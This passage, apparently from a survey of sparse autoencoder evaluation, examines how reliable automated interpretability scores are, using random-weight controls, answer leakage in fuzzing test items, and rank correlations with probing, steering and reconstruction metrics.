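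Giving dominant latents more weight can also change how designs rank. In the table below, the middle column gives the average DAME score for the most dominant quarter of latents, and the last column gives the average for the other three quarters.

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Other latents |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 70.2 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 67.4 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 59.1 |
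| ReLU | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 57.6 |

P-anneal ranks first and JumpReLU last in both columns. TopK leads Gated by 5.2 points on the less dominant latents but trails it by 1.6 on the most dominant ones, where BatchTopK's lead over Matryoshka also disappears. These are averages over SAEs with different widths, L0 values and language models, so they don't establish which design is better. P-anneal's lead in particular may come from the language models, because its SAEs cover only two of them. The gap between dominant and other latents was not significant for Gated and JumpReLU, possibly because these SAEs had a high L0.

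Duplicate latents are a separate problem that no average of latents' scores can reveal. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. To check this measure, they compared the descriptions of 95,206 pairs of latents and found that pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

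Some duplicates divide one concept by context, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, a dictionary might have several latents for colour instead of one, each active on colour words in a different kind of sentence. The average counts each of these latents separately, as it does with feature splitting.

Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, and the colour latent scores 0.95 while the other nine score 0.80 each, for an average of 0.815. If retraining splits the colour latent into four that each score 0.95, and three of the other concepts lose their latents to make room, the average rises to 0.86.

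## Control tests with random dictionaries and uninformative explanations

A negative control is a test on something that ought to fail. If a deliberately meaningless dictionary scores about as well as a trained one, researchers can't trust the score to rank two trained dictionaries, which usually differ much less. A control also helps researchers judge how large a difference in scores is. In Chanin's tests, an SAE with random weights scored 0.694 and a trained one 0.790, a gap of 0.096. The two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths were 0.019 apart in the full evaluation, about a fifth of that gap.

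Researchers have randomised parts of the dictionary, the language model it was trained on, and the descriptions given to the scorer. What a control shows depends on which of these they randomised.

### Dictionaries with a random half

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one half could learn little or nothing. Their main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. There are three baselines:

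- **Frozen Decoder:** each latent's direction is a random vector that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen Encoder:** random weights determine which tokens each latent responds to, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

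The interpretability test is a detection task with a chance level of 0.5. GPT-4o mini describes each of 200 random latents based on up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. The test then measures how well a separate call distinguishes 50 activating passages of varying strength from 50 random inactive ones. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL editing |
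|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | high | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These comparisons use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all three. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is level with the trained SAE on editing but scores 0.126 lower on probing with five latents. The Frozen Decoder is close to the trained SAE on single-latent probing but scores 0.166 lower on editing. The researchers also picked the better of two random initialisations for each baseline. For the Frozen Decoder, they drew the vectors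 from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the random directions followed the overall shape of the data.

"Match" overstates how well the baselines do on probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines 30 times per metric across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 on editing. Three seeds are also too few to establish a tie. In the table, the Frozen Decoder's deficit of 0.029 on single-latent probing has a standard error of about 0.017, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured one.

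The results also depend on the layer. At layer 19, the fully trained JumpReLU SAE scores 0.813 on single-latent probing and its best baseline scores 0.736. On editing, every SAE at that layer, including the trained ones, scores between 0.49 and 0.51. This tie shows that the editing test doesn't work well at layer 19, so it provides little information about the baselines.

The interpretability result comes from a single run. If scores within a dictionary have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 latents has a standard error of 0.01. A gap of 0.02 would then be two standard errors, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder may be slightly worse than the trained SAE. But a researcher who saw scores of 0.90 and 0.88 for two new designs would probably consider them similar, and would not suspect that one had been prevented from learning its directions freely.

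### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can't have found the model's real features. Each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting vector, and in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, only a tiny fraction of directions are that close to any one starting vector. They calculate that the chance of a given feature direction being that close to any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below $10^{-315}$.

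The calculation rules out an exact match, but the constraint still leaves a lot of room to learn. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $f$. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point substantially towards any feature, although it always keeps a large random component.

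Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 limits a latent's similarity to a perpendicular feature to at most 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.681 and the single-latent probing score falls from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small, so the argument against the two metrics doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit. Korznikov and colleagues do not report interpretability scores for the tighter limits.

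### Why the decoder does not affect the score

In Chanin's tests, shuffling the decoder left the interpretability score at 0.790. The score couldn't change, because the latents' activations alone determine which passages the explainer gets and which of the scorer's answers count as correct. The encoder produces these activations, so each latent was still active on the same tokens. Replacing the decoder with zeros would have given the same score.

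The Frozen Decoder is a more informative test because its encoder was trained with random decoder directions and might have learned different activation patterns. High scores show that an encoder can learn describable patterns even when training can't change the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large set of random vectors, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

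Chanin's random SAE had no trained part at all. A latent with random encoder weights responds to a weighted sum of everything in the activation vector, with a small weight on each feature. The tokens that pass its threshold often have no single feature in common, so there is little for a description to capture. Its score was 0.096 below the trained SAE's, about eleven times the standard error of that difference, and close to what a scorer could get by guessing. The random SAE had almost the same L0 as the original (124.5 against 124.7), so sparsity can't explain the drop. (It did use one threshold for all latents, whereas the original has a learned threshold for each, ranging from 2.6 to 16.8. This may account for part of the gap.)

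The Frozen Encoder fits the same explanation. Its activation patterns are also random projections, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, although its decoder was fully trained. On probing with five latents, which also depends only on the encoder, it scored 0.731 against 0.849 for the trained SAE. Chanin's random SAE trailed by about as much on a similar test, scoring 0.744 against 0.858.

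The interpretability score can therefore detect an encoder that has learned nothing. It would miss a design change that improved only the latents' directions.

RAVEL, an editing score, uses both the encoder and the decoder of an SAE. Chanin's shuffled decoder scored only 0.290 on it, while the Frozen Decoder scored 0.554 despite its random directions, because its encoder had been trained to fit them. Freezing one half of an SAE still lets the other half learn, so a frozen baseline's success doesn't show that a meaningless dictionary can pass.

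### Dictionaries trained on random language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model: Pythia before any training, Pythia with all its trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and Pythia with the same replacement everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output).

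They also ran a noise control on the trained model, replacing each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The word "shore", for example, had a different vector in every sentence, so no latent could learn to detect it.

The researchers scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as explainer and scorer. On the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection results were similar. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This pattern is consistent with Bricken and colleagues, who found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

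A random language model can produce describable latents because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. The word starts with a fixed vector, and the random layers transform that vector by fixed rules. Heap and colleagues show the simplest case with a little algebra. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

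$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An SAE can therefore find sparse structure after a random layer because the structure was already in the text. In small simulations, random networks with a nonlinear layer also seemed to make data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

The latents themselves did differ between trained and random models. To measure this, the researchers took each latent's strongest passages and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

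$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits.

The average entropy rose from early layers to late ones in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. One latent from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A latent from the trained model activated on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development agencies.

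Comparing individual latents also revealed a difference that was not visible in the averages. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Such latents are better evidence that the language model has learned something, but they count no more in an average than a latent for a single word.

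Two further experiments bear more directly on ranking dictionaries: interpretability scores fell when an SAE was severely undertrained, but changed little when its capacity was greatly reduced. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried a much smaller SAE, with two latents per activation dimension instead of 64, and only four active at a time. It reconstructed activations clearly worse than the larger SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar. They also trained an SAE on only 1 million tokens, and its scores fell sharply in the later layers.

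### Answers hidden in the test items

The random-weight controls test the dictionary or the language model. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, instead tests whether the questions in an interpretability test can be answered from the test items alone. If they can, a high score may not depend on the description.

Most of the evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents, their descriptions and the results of past scoring runs. Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small, which had 1,001 stored fuzzing runs between them, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical latent has twenty activating passages and five inactive ones. Because this mixture is uneven, Chen used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating and inactive passages and is 0.5 at chance.

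The problem begins when the pipeline centres a 17-token window on the latent's strongest activation, which makes the ninth token the peak in 91.3% of activating passages. Fuzzing then marks the most active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In the inactive passages, the code marks random tokens but resets the random seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every inactive passage, and almost never on the ninth token.

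For example, suppose the windows for latent 4,711, the invented latent for the water's edge, are only five words long. The activating passages are "along the shore in spring" and "from the bank at dusk", with "shore" and "bank" marked. The inactive passage is "committee adjourned until next March", with the first and last words marked. Anyone can get all three right by answering "yes" only when the third word is marked, without knowing what the latent is supposed to mean.

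On the real items, this rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had the descriptions averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks on inactive passages were instead placed at random, about one in five of these passages would have its centre marked, since they have an average of 3.6 marks on 17 tokens. The rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority.

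A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty and scores 0.969, regardless of where the marks are. It works because inactive passages have more marks than activating ones (3.6 against 1.9 on average), since the code uses a stricter cut-off when it marks active tokens. The table compares both kinds of rule on three sets of fuzzing items.

| Fuzzing items | Rule based on one position | Rule based on number of marks | Stored language-model scorers |
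|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current pipeline | 0.978 | 0.944 | none |

The Gemma items use longer windows without centring, so the position rule fails there but the count rule still works. EleutherAI's pipeline, delphi, no longer centres passages by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive passage and in only 4.3% of activating ones. Chen also found that delphi reuses a seed when it draws examples, so 10 of the 50 test passages for each latent had already gone to the explainer. This overlap could raise detection scores as well as fuzzing scores.

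SAEBench shows its test passages without marks, so none of these rules can work on it. Skip transcoders' lead over SAEs doesn't depend on marks either, since they scored higher on detection, which uses no marks, as well as on fuzzing.

Simulation tests can contain similar clues. On Neuronpedia's centred passages, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not receive the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this clue.

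Chen also derives how well any rule based only on the marks could do. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in activating and inactive passages, the best possible balanced accuracy is

$$\text{BA}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The remedy is to copy each inactive passage's marks from a randomly chosen activating passage. The two distributions would then be the same, and no rule based on marks could beat 0.5 on average. Chen has not built such a test.

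### Did the scorers use the clues?

Even if a simple rule can pass a test, the language models may have passed it in a different way. Giving the scorer another latent's description, with everything else unchanged, can help check this. If the score stays high, the description can't be the reason.

For this test, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web text for 49 of the latents, with the peak activity at a random position. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Always predicting activity at the best single position scored about the same as the shuffled descriptions, at 0.015. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

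The same check on detection is the most relevant to SAEBench. On 50 of Neuronpedia's latents, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the right descriptions and 0.504 with shuffled ones. With unmarked passages, the score depended almost entirely on the description. This result covers only one scorer and one SAE, but nothing suggests that unmarked passages reveal the answer.

There is less evidence about the older fuzzing runs, because Chen could not repeat them with shuffled descriptions. However, sixteen items had marks that contradicted the centre rule, so a language model that relied on this clue alone would have misjudged them. Three models accepted nine, nine and ten of the eleven activating passages with no mark on the centre token, and each rejected all five inactive passages with a mark there. The models seem to have based their answers on the text, but sixteen items are too few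 to rule out some use of the clue.

It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They were more accurate on latents where the count rule also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models could have used the number of marks, or both the models and the rule could do better on latents that are active on one or two sharply defined tokens.

Heap and colleagues' noise control is some further evidence that their scorer did not get the answers from the fuzzing marks. Their fuzzing code was based on delphi, whose marks now give away the answers. If the marks also did so then, and the scorer had relied on them, the noise control should have scored well too, but it scored near chance.

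### Do the clues change the order of latents?

A clue that raised every latent's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Chen checked whether the ranking changed by comparing Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages with its scores for the same 49 latents on the new windows. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower. But the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, so the latents stayed in roughly the same order.

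Chen decided in advance to count the clue (how well the middle-token prediction did for each latent) as harmful only if the scores on centred passages correlated more strongly with it than with the scores on the new windows. The correlation was 0.512 with the clue and 0.732 with the new-window scores. Chen concludes that the clue affects the scores, but that the study does not show that it changes the ranking of the latents.

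This doesn't prove that the order is safe from distortion. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it usually detected harm only when the clue made up at least 60% of the mixture, so a smaller distortion could go unnoticed. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in their share of inactive text. Either difference could have lowered the scores or changed the order, so the drop from 0.478 to 0.331 can't be attributed to the clue alone.

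The study also provides no evidence about how whole dictionaries would rank, because all 49 latents come from one SAE. If two dictionaries differ in how many tokens their latents are usually active on, the number of marks could reveal the correct answer more often for one than for the other. The average scores would then differ even if the descriptions were equally good. Chen did not test this. Researchers comparing dictionaries by fuzzing could check for it by running the position and count rules on both dictionaries and seeing whether the rules alone produce a gap in scores.

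### When a high control score is not an error

A defender of the interpretability score could accept all of the results on random language models without concluding that the score is flawed. A latent that is active on every occurrence of "trainers" and nothing else has a simple, accurate description, whether or not the language model has been trained. The scorer predicts the latent's activations correctly, so the high score is deserved. Heap and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a random network still does basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might be interpreting that computation faithfully.

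This defence is right about what the score measures, which is how well a description predicts when a latent is active. By that measure, the random models' latents may really be as good as the trained models'. The defence also covers the shuffled decoder, whose latents are exactly as predictable as before. It doesn't cover the clues in the fuzzing items, which are a fault in the test, because a rule can use them while ignoring both the text and the description, and so without finding any structure in the latent.

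The defence helps someone choosing between dictionaries less. In this invented example, both dictionaries have latents for single words that score 0.95 and latents for wider concepts that score 0.75, and they differ only in how many of each they have.

| Dictionary | Single-word latents | Wider concepts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.91 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.85 |

Every score is accurate, and A scores 0.06 higher than B. But an SAE trained on an untrained model could learn many of A's latents, so anyone who wants to know what the language model has learned would probably prefer B. It is still unclear whether real designs differ this much in their share of single-word latents. Reporting each dictionary's average entropy next to its score would help answer this, and it would take little extra work because the activations are already recorded.

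Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen baselines alongside any new design and checking that the design clearly beats them. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics card, so most groups could do this. For the interpretability score, the Frozen Encoder is the more useful baseline because it tests the half of the SAE that the score depends on. A design that beats it has learned activation patterns that are easier to describe than random ones, though they could still be patterns for single words.

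## Agreement with probing, steering and reconstruction

Control tests show whether a meaningless dictionary can get a high interpretability score, but not whether the highest-ranked trained dictionaries are good for anything else. To find out, researchers compare the interpretability ranking with rankings by other measures, such as probing accuracy, reconstruction error or success at steering the language model. If the rankings agree, the score may reflect a quality that matters beyond explanations. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the metrics may measure different qualities, or at least one of them may be noisy or invalid.

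### Rank correlation

Interpretability scores and probing accuracies have different scales, so researchers usually compare the order of the dictionaries. The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ dictionaries without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between dictionary $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Here is an invented example:

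| Dictionary | Interpretability score | Rank | Probing accuracy | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 2 | 0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.83 | 3 | 0.72 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.80 | 4 | 0.76 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

Four dictionaries have only 24 possible orders. A random order by probing would give a correlation of 0.4 or more 9 times in 24. A perfect match and a perfect reversal would each occur once in 24 times, so even the strongest possible result is not significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.4 becomes significant with about 25 dictionaries.

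### How far SAEBench's metrics agree

Chanin computed rank correlations between SAEBench's metrics for the two sets of SAEs described earlier (the four very different ones and the four variants of one Matryoshka design). Chanin dropped the metrics that varied more between checkpoints than between SAEs, then averaged the correlations over all pairs of the remaining metrics.

| SAEs | Metrics kept | Pairs of metrics | Average rank correlation |
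|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 30 | 435 | 0.44 |
| Similar | 17 | 136 | 0.08 |

Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

An average over hundreds of pairs varies much less by chance than a single correlation. If 30 metrics ranked four SAEs independently and at random, the average correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so chance could not produce 0.44. With 17 metrics, the standard deviation would be about 0.05, so 0.08 is compatible with no agreement.

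However, the metrics are not independent. Many are versions of SCR, TPP or sparse probing that differ only in the number of latents, and others are closely related measures of reconstruction. Pairs from the same family can raise the average. The first set also has only two designs and two sparsity levels, so many metrics would agree if they all gave better scores at the same sparsity level.

The interpretability score is one of the 30 metrics in the first set, but the averages pool all pairs of metrics, so they don't show how well this score agrees with probing or reconstruction. The contradictions that Chanin picks out involve other metrics. For example, the scores for sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents have a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs. With four SAEs, a correlation that low or lower occurs by chance 9 times in 24.

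It helps to compare the 0.08 with how well each metric agrees with itself. Every metric has three rankings of the four similar variants, one for each training seed. The average correlation between two of these rankings, over 34 metrics, is only about 0.24, well below the interpretability score's 0.67, and for most versions of SCR it is negative. Metrics that can't reproduce their own rankings can't agree much with one another, so 0.08 is weak evidence that they measure different things. (The comparison is rough, because two metrics applied to the same trained SAEs share the luck of that training run.)

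### Opposite trends with width and sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated far more SAEs and described how each metric changes with width and L0. Loss recovered and the interpretability score both generally rise with width, but a higher L0 tends to raise loss recovered and lower the interpretability score.

The correlation between the two metrics therefore depends on which SAEs are in the comparison, as in this invented example:

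| Latents | L0 | Interpretability score | Rank | Loss recovered | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 40 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.98 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10, so the rank correlation is 0. Yet the two metrics are closely related. The wider dictionary is better on both at each L0, while the sparser one is easier to explain but reconstructs less well at each width. The correlation would be positive in a set with more widths and fewer L0 values, and negative in a set with the opposite mix.

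Sparse probing varies less regularly with L0, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it is sometimes best at moderate values. In those cases, raising L0 to that level improves probing but lowers the interpretability score, and raising it further worsens both. Scores on RAVEL and TPP are best at even higher values, above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

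None of these trends shows whether the metrics agree on which designs are better. To test this, researchers would have to correlate the metrics' scores across many designs at the same width and L0, preferably with several training runs of each.

### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering, which pushes a language model's output towards a concept by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs have about 16,000 latents each and cover five designs (BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK) and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820.

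To steer with latent $f$, the researchers replace the activation vector $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

where $v_f$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m_f$ is a scale such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They steered with 100 latents per SAE while the model answered ten ordinary instructions, and tried six strengths. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria: whether it expressed the latent's concept ($C$), whether it stayed on the topic of the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The criteria come from AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). An answer's score is the harmonic mean

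$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the best strength for each latent on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

Steering mostly failed, with average scores between 0.133 and 0.171 out of 2, depending on the language model. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at least 82% of the answers must have scored zero.

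Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of SAEs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the first invented example above, interpretability and probing put four of the six pairs of dictionaries in the same order, so $\tau$ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. For the 90 SAEs, $\tau$ between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. So the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

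Two thirds of these pairs compare SAEs from different language models, a choice that users rarely face. Within a single language model, the average correlation was 0.33. Among SAEs with similar L0, which is closer to how benchmarks compare designs, it was only 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The next table gives the result at each L0. The last column is calculated from $\tau$ and ignores ties.

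| L0 | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, five from each language model. Chance alone would give a value between about −0.37 and 0.37 95% of the time, so only the first row is clearly different from zero. Still, the association seems strongest in sparse SAEs, which researchers mostly use. The interpretability test is harder to trust at high L0, because many of its random passages may contain activations.

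Noise probably weakens the correlation further, because each interpretability score in this study is an average over only 100 latents. In Chanin's runs with 200 latents, the score had a standard deviation of 0.010, which implies about 0.014 with 100. The scores of two equally interpretable SAEs would then typically differ by about 0.02. However, the correlation may be raised by a description that both tests share. The steering test appears to use the latent's description from the interpretability test as its concept, so a bad description would lower both scores.

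### Steering with selected latents

Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues tried to select those with a larger effect. They amplified one latent at a time by a factor of ten after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. They then steered with the latents that raised or lowered this probability the most.

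Selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents and kept the best, so part of the gain may be luck. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but their average scores for the two methods imply about 30%. They may have calculated the percentage improvement for each SAE and then averaged those percentages.

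They then correlated each SAE's interpretability score with its steering gain and got −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. In the abstract, they describe this as the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishing for the most effective latents. But the gain is the percentage improvement over the same SAE's score before selection, and a good SAE can have a small gain:

| SAE (invented) | Interpretability score | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Gain |
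|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

Q is more interpretable than P and steers better both before and after selection, yet P gains more from selection. Interpretability can therefore correlate positively with the final steering score even when its correlation with the gain is near zero. The correlation of −0.069 shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but not whether it predicts how well the SAE steers afterwards. The interpretability score in this analysis also describes the SAE as a whole, not the selected latents.

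### Noise or a separate quality

A defender of the interpretability score would expect it to agree only weakly with steering. The score depends only on when latents are active, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder, while steering depends on the latents' decoder directions. On this view, the score belongs in the suite because it measures something the other metrics don't. If it agreed perfectly with probing, using a language model to compute it would be unnecessary.

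A critic would reply that random numbers also disagree with every other metric. To separate these two readings, researchers first need to know how repeatable each metric is. Let $R_x$ and $R_y$ be the reliabilities of two metrics, meaning the share of each one's variance that would recur in a repeated measurement. If their errors are independent, the observed correlation is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

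If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.6. The formula for this correction is meant for ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for rank correlations. To apply it to the steering result, researchers would have to repeat both evaluations on the same SAEs.

Chanin's four similar variants show a disagreement that recurs across training runs, which is better evidence that the metrics measure separate qualities. The variant with one nested portion ranks first on reconstruction error for all three seeds, while the variant with two nested portions ranks first on the sae-probes test with five latents for all three. If a metric ranked the variants at random, the same variant would come first for all three seeds only 1 time in 16. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although Chanin tested many metrics, and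 some could produce a consistent winner by chance.

No design wins as consistently on the interpretability score, so the score's disagreements with other metrics on these SAEs could still be noise. The evidence that it measures a separate quality is much stronger for large differences, such as a shuffled decoder or a large change in L0, than for the small differences between recent designs.

Automated interpretability scores can be repeatable without being valid, since SAEs trained on language models with random weights also get high scores. To test validity, researchers need dictionaries whose quality they know by some other means.

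### Known features without text

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each vector is

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when the feature is absent) and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are present in an average vector. Some features are common and most are rare. Two thirds of them form trees, in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is, as a golden retriever is always a dog.

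Because the true directions are known, the researchers can compare them with the SAE's latents. One measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features and $w_j$ the direction of latent $j$. MCC tests the decoder, while a second measure, $F_1$, tests whether each latent is active when, and only when, its feature is present.

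Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the vector not yet reconstructed. They improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. So ranking designs by reconstruction can give the wrong order even in a setting that matches the assumptions behind SAEs.

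In the later audit, Chanin used the same synthetic data to test SAEBench's metrics on 35 SAEs. The table gives rank correlations between probing accuracy and MCC for probes with 1, 4 and 16 latents.

| What the probe has to recognise | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

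The common features are the 4,096 most frequent ones, which an SAE with 4,096 latents could be expected to learn. With 35 SAEs, correlations beyond about ±0.34 are significant, so probing accuracy correlates significantly with MCC on common features but not on rare ones. But probing accuracy gets close to its maximum too early to distinguish good SAEs. When probes used 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

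Probing agreed less with $F_1$ than with MCC. For single common features and 16 latents, its correlation was −0.22 with $F_1$ and 0.49 with MCC. As L0 increases, MCC usually rises or levels off, while $F_1$ falls in most designs because more latents are active when their features are absent. Two reasonable measures of quality can therefore rank SAEs differently even when the true features are known. The interpretability score depends on when latents are active, so it may be closer to $F_1$ than to MCC. If so, the score could be valid and still disagree with probing.

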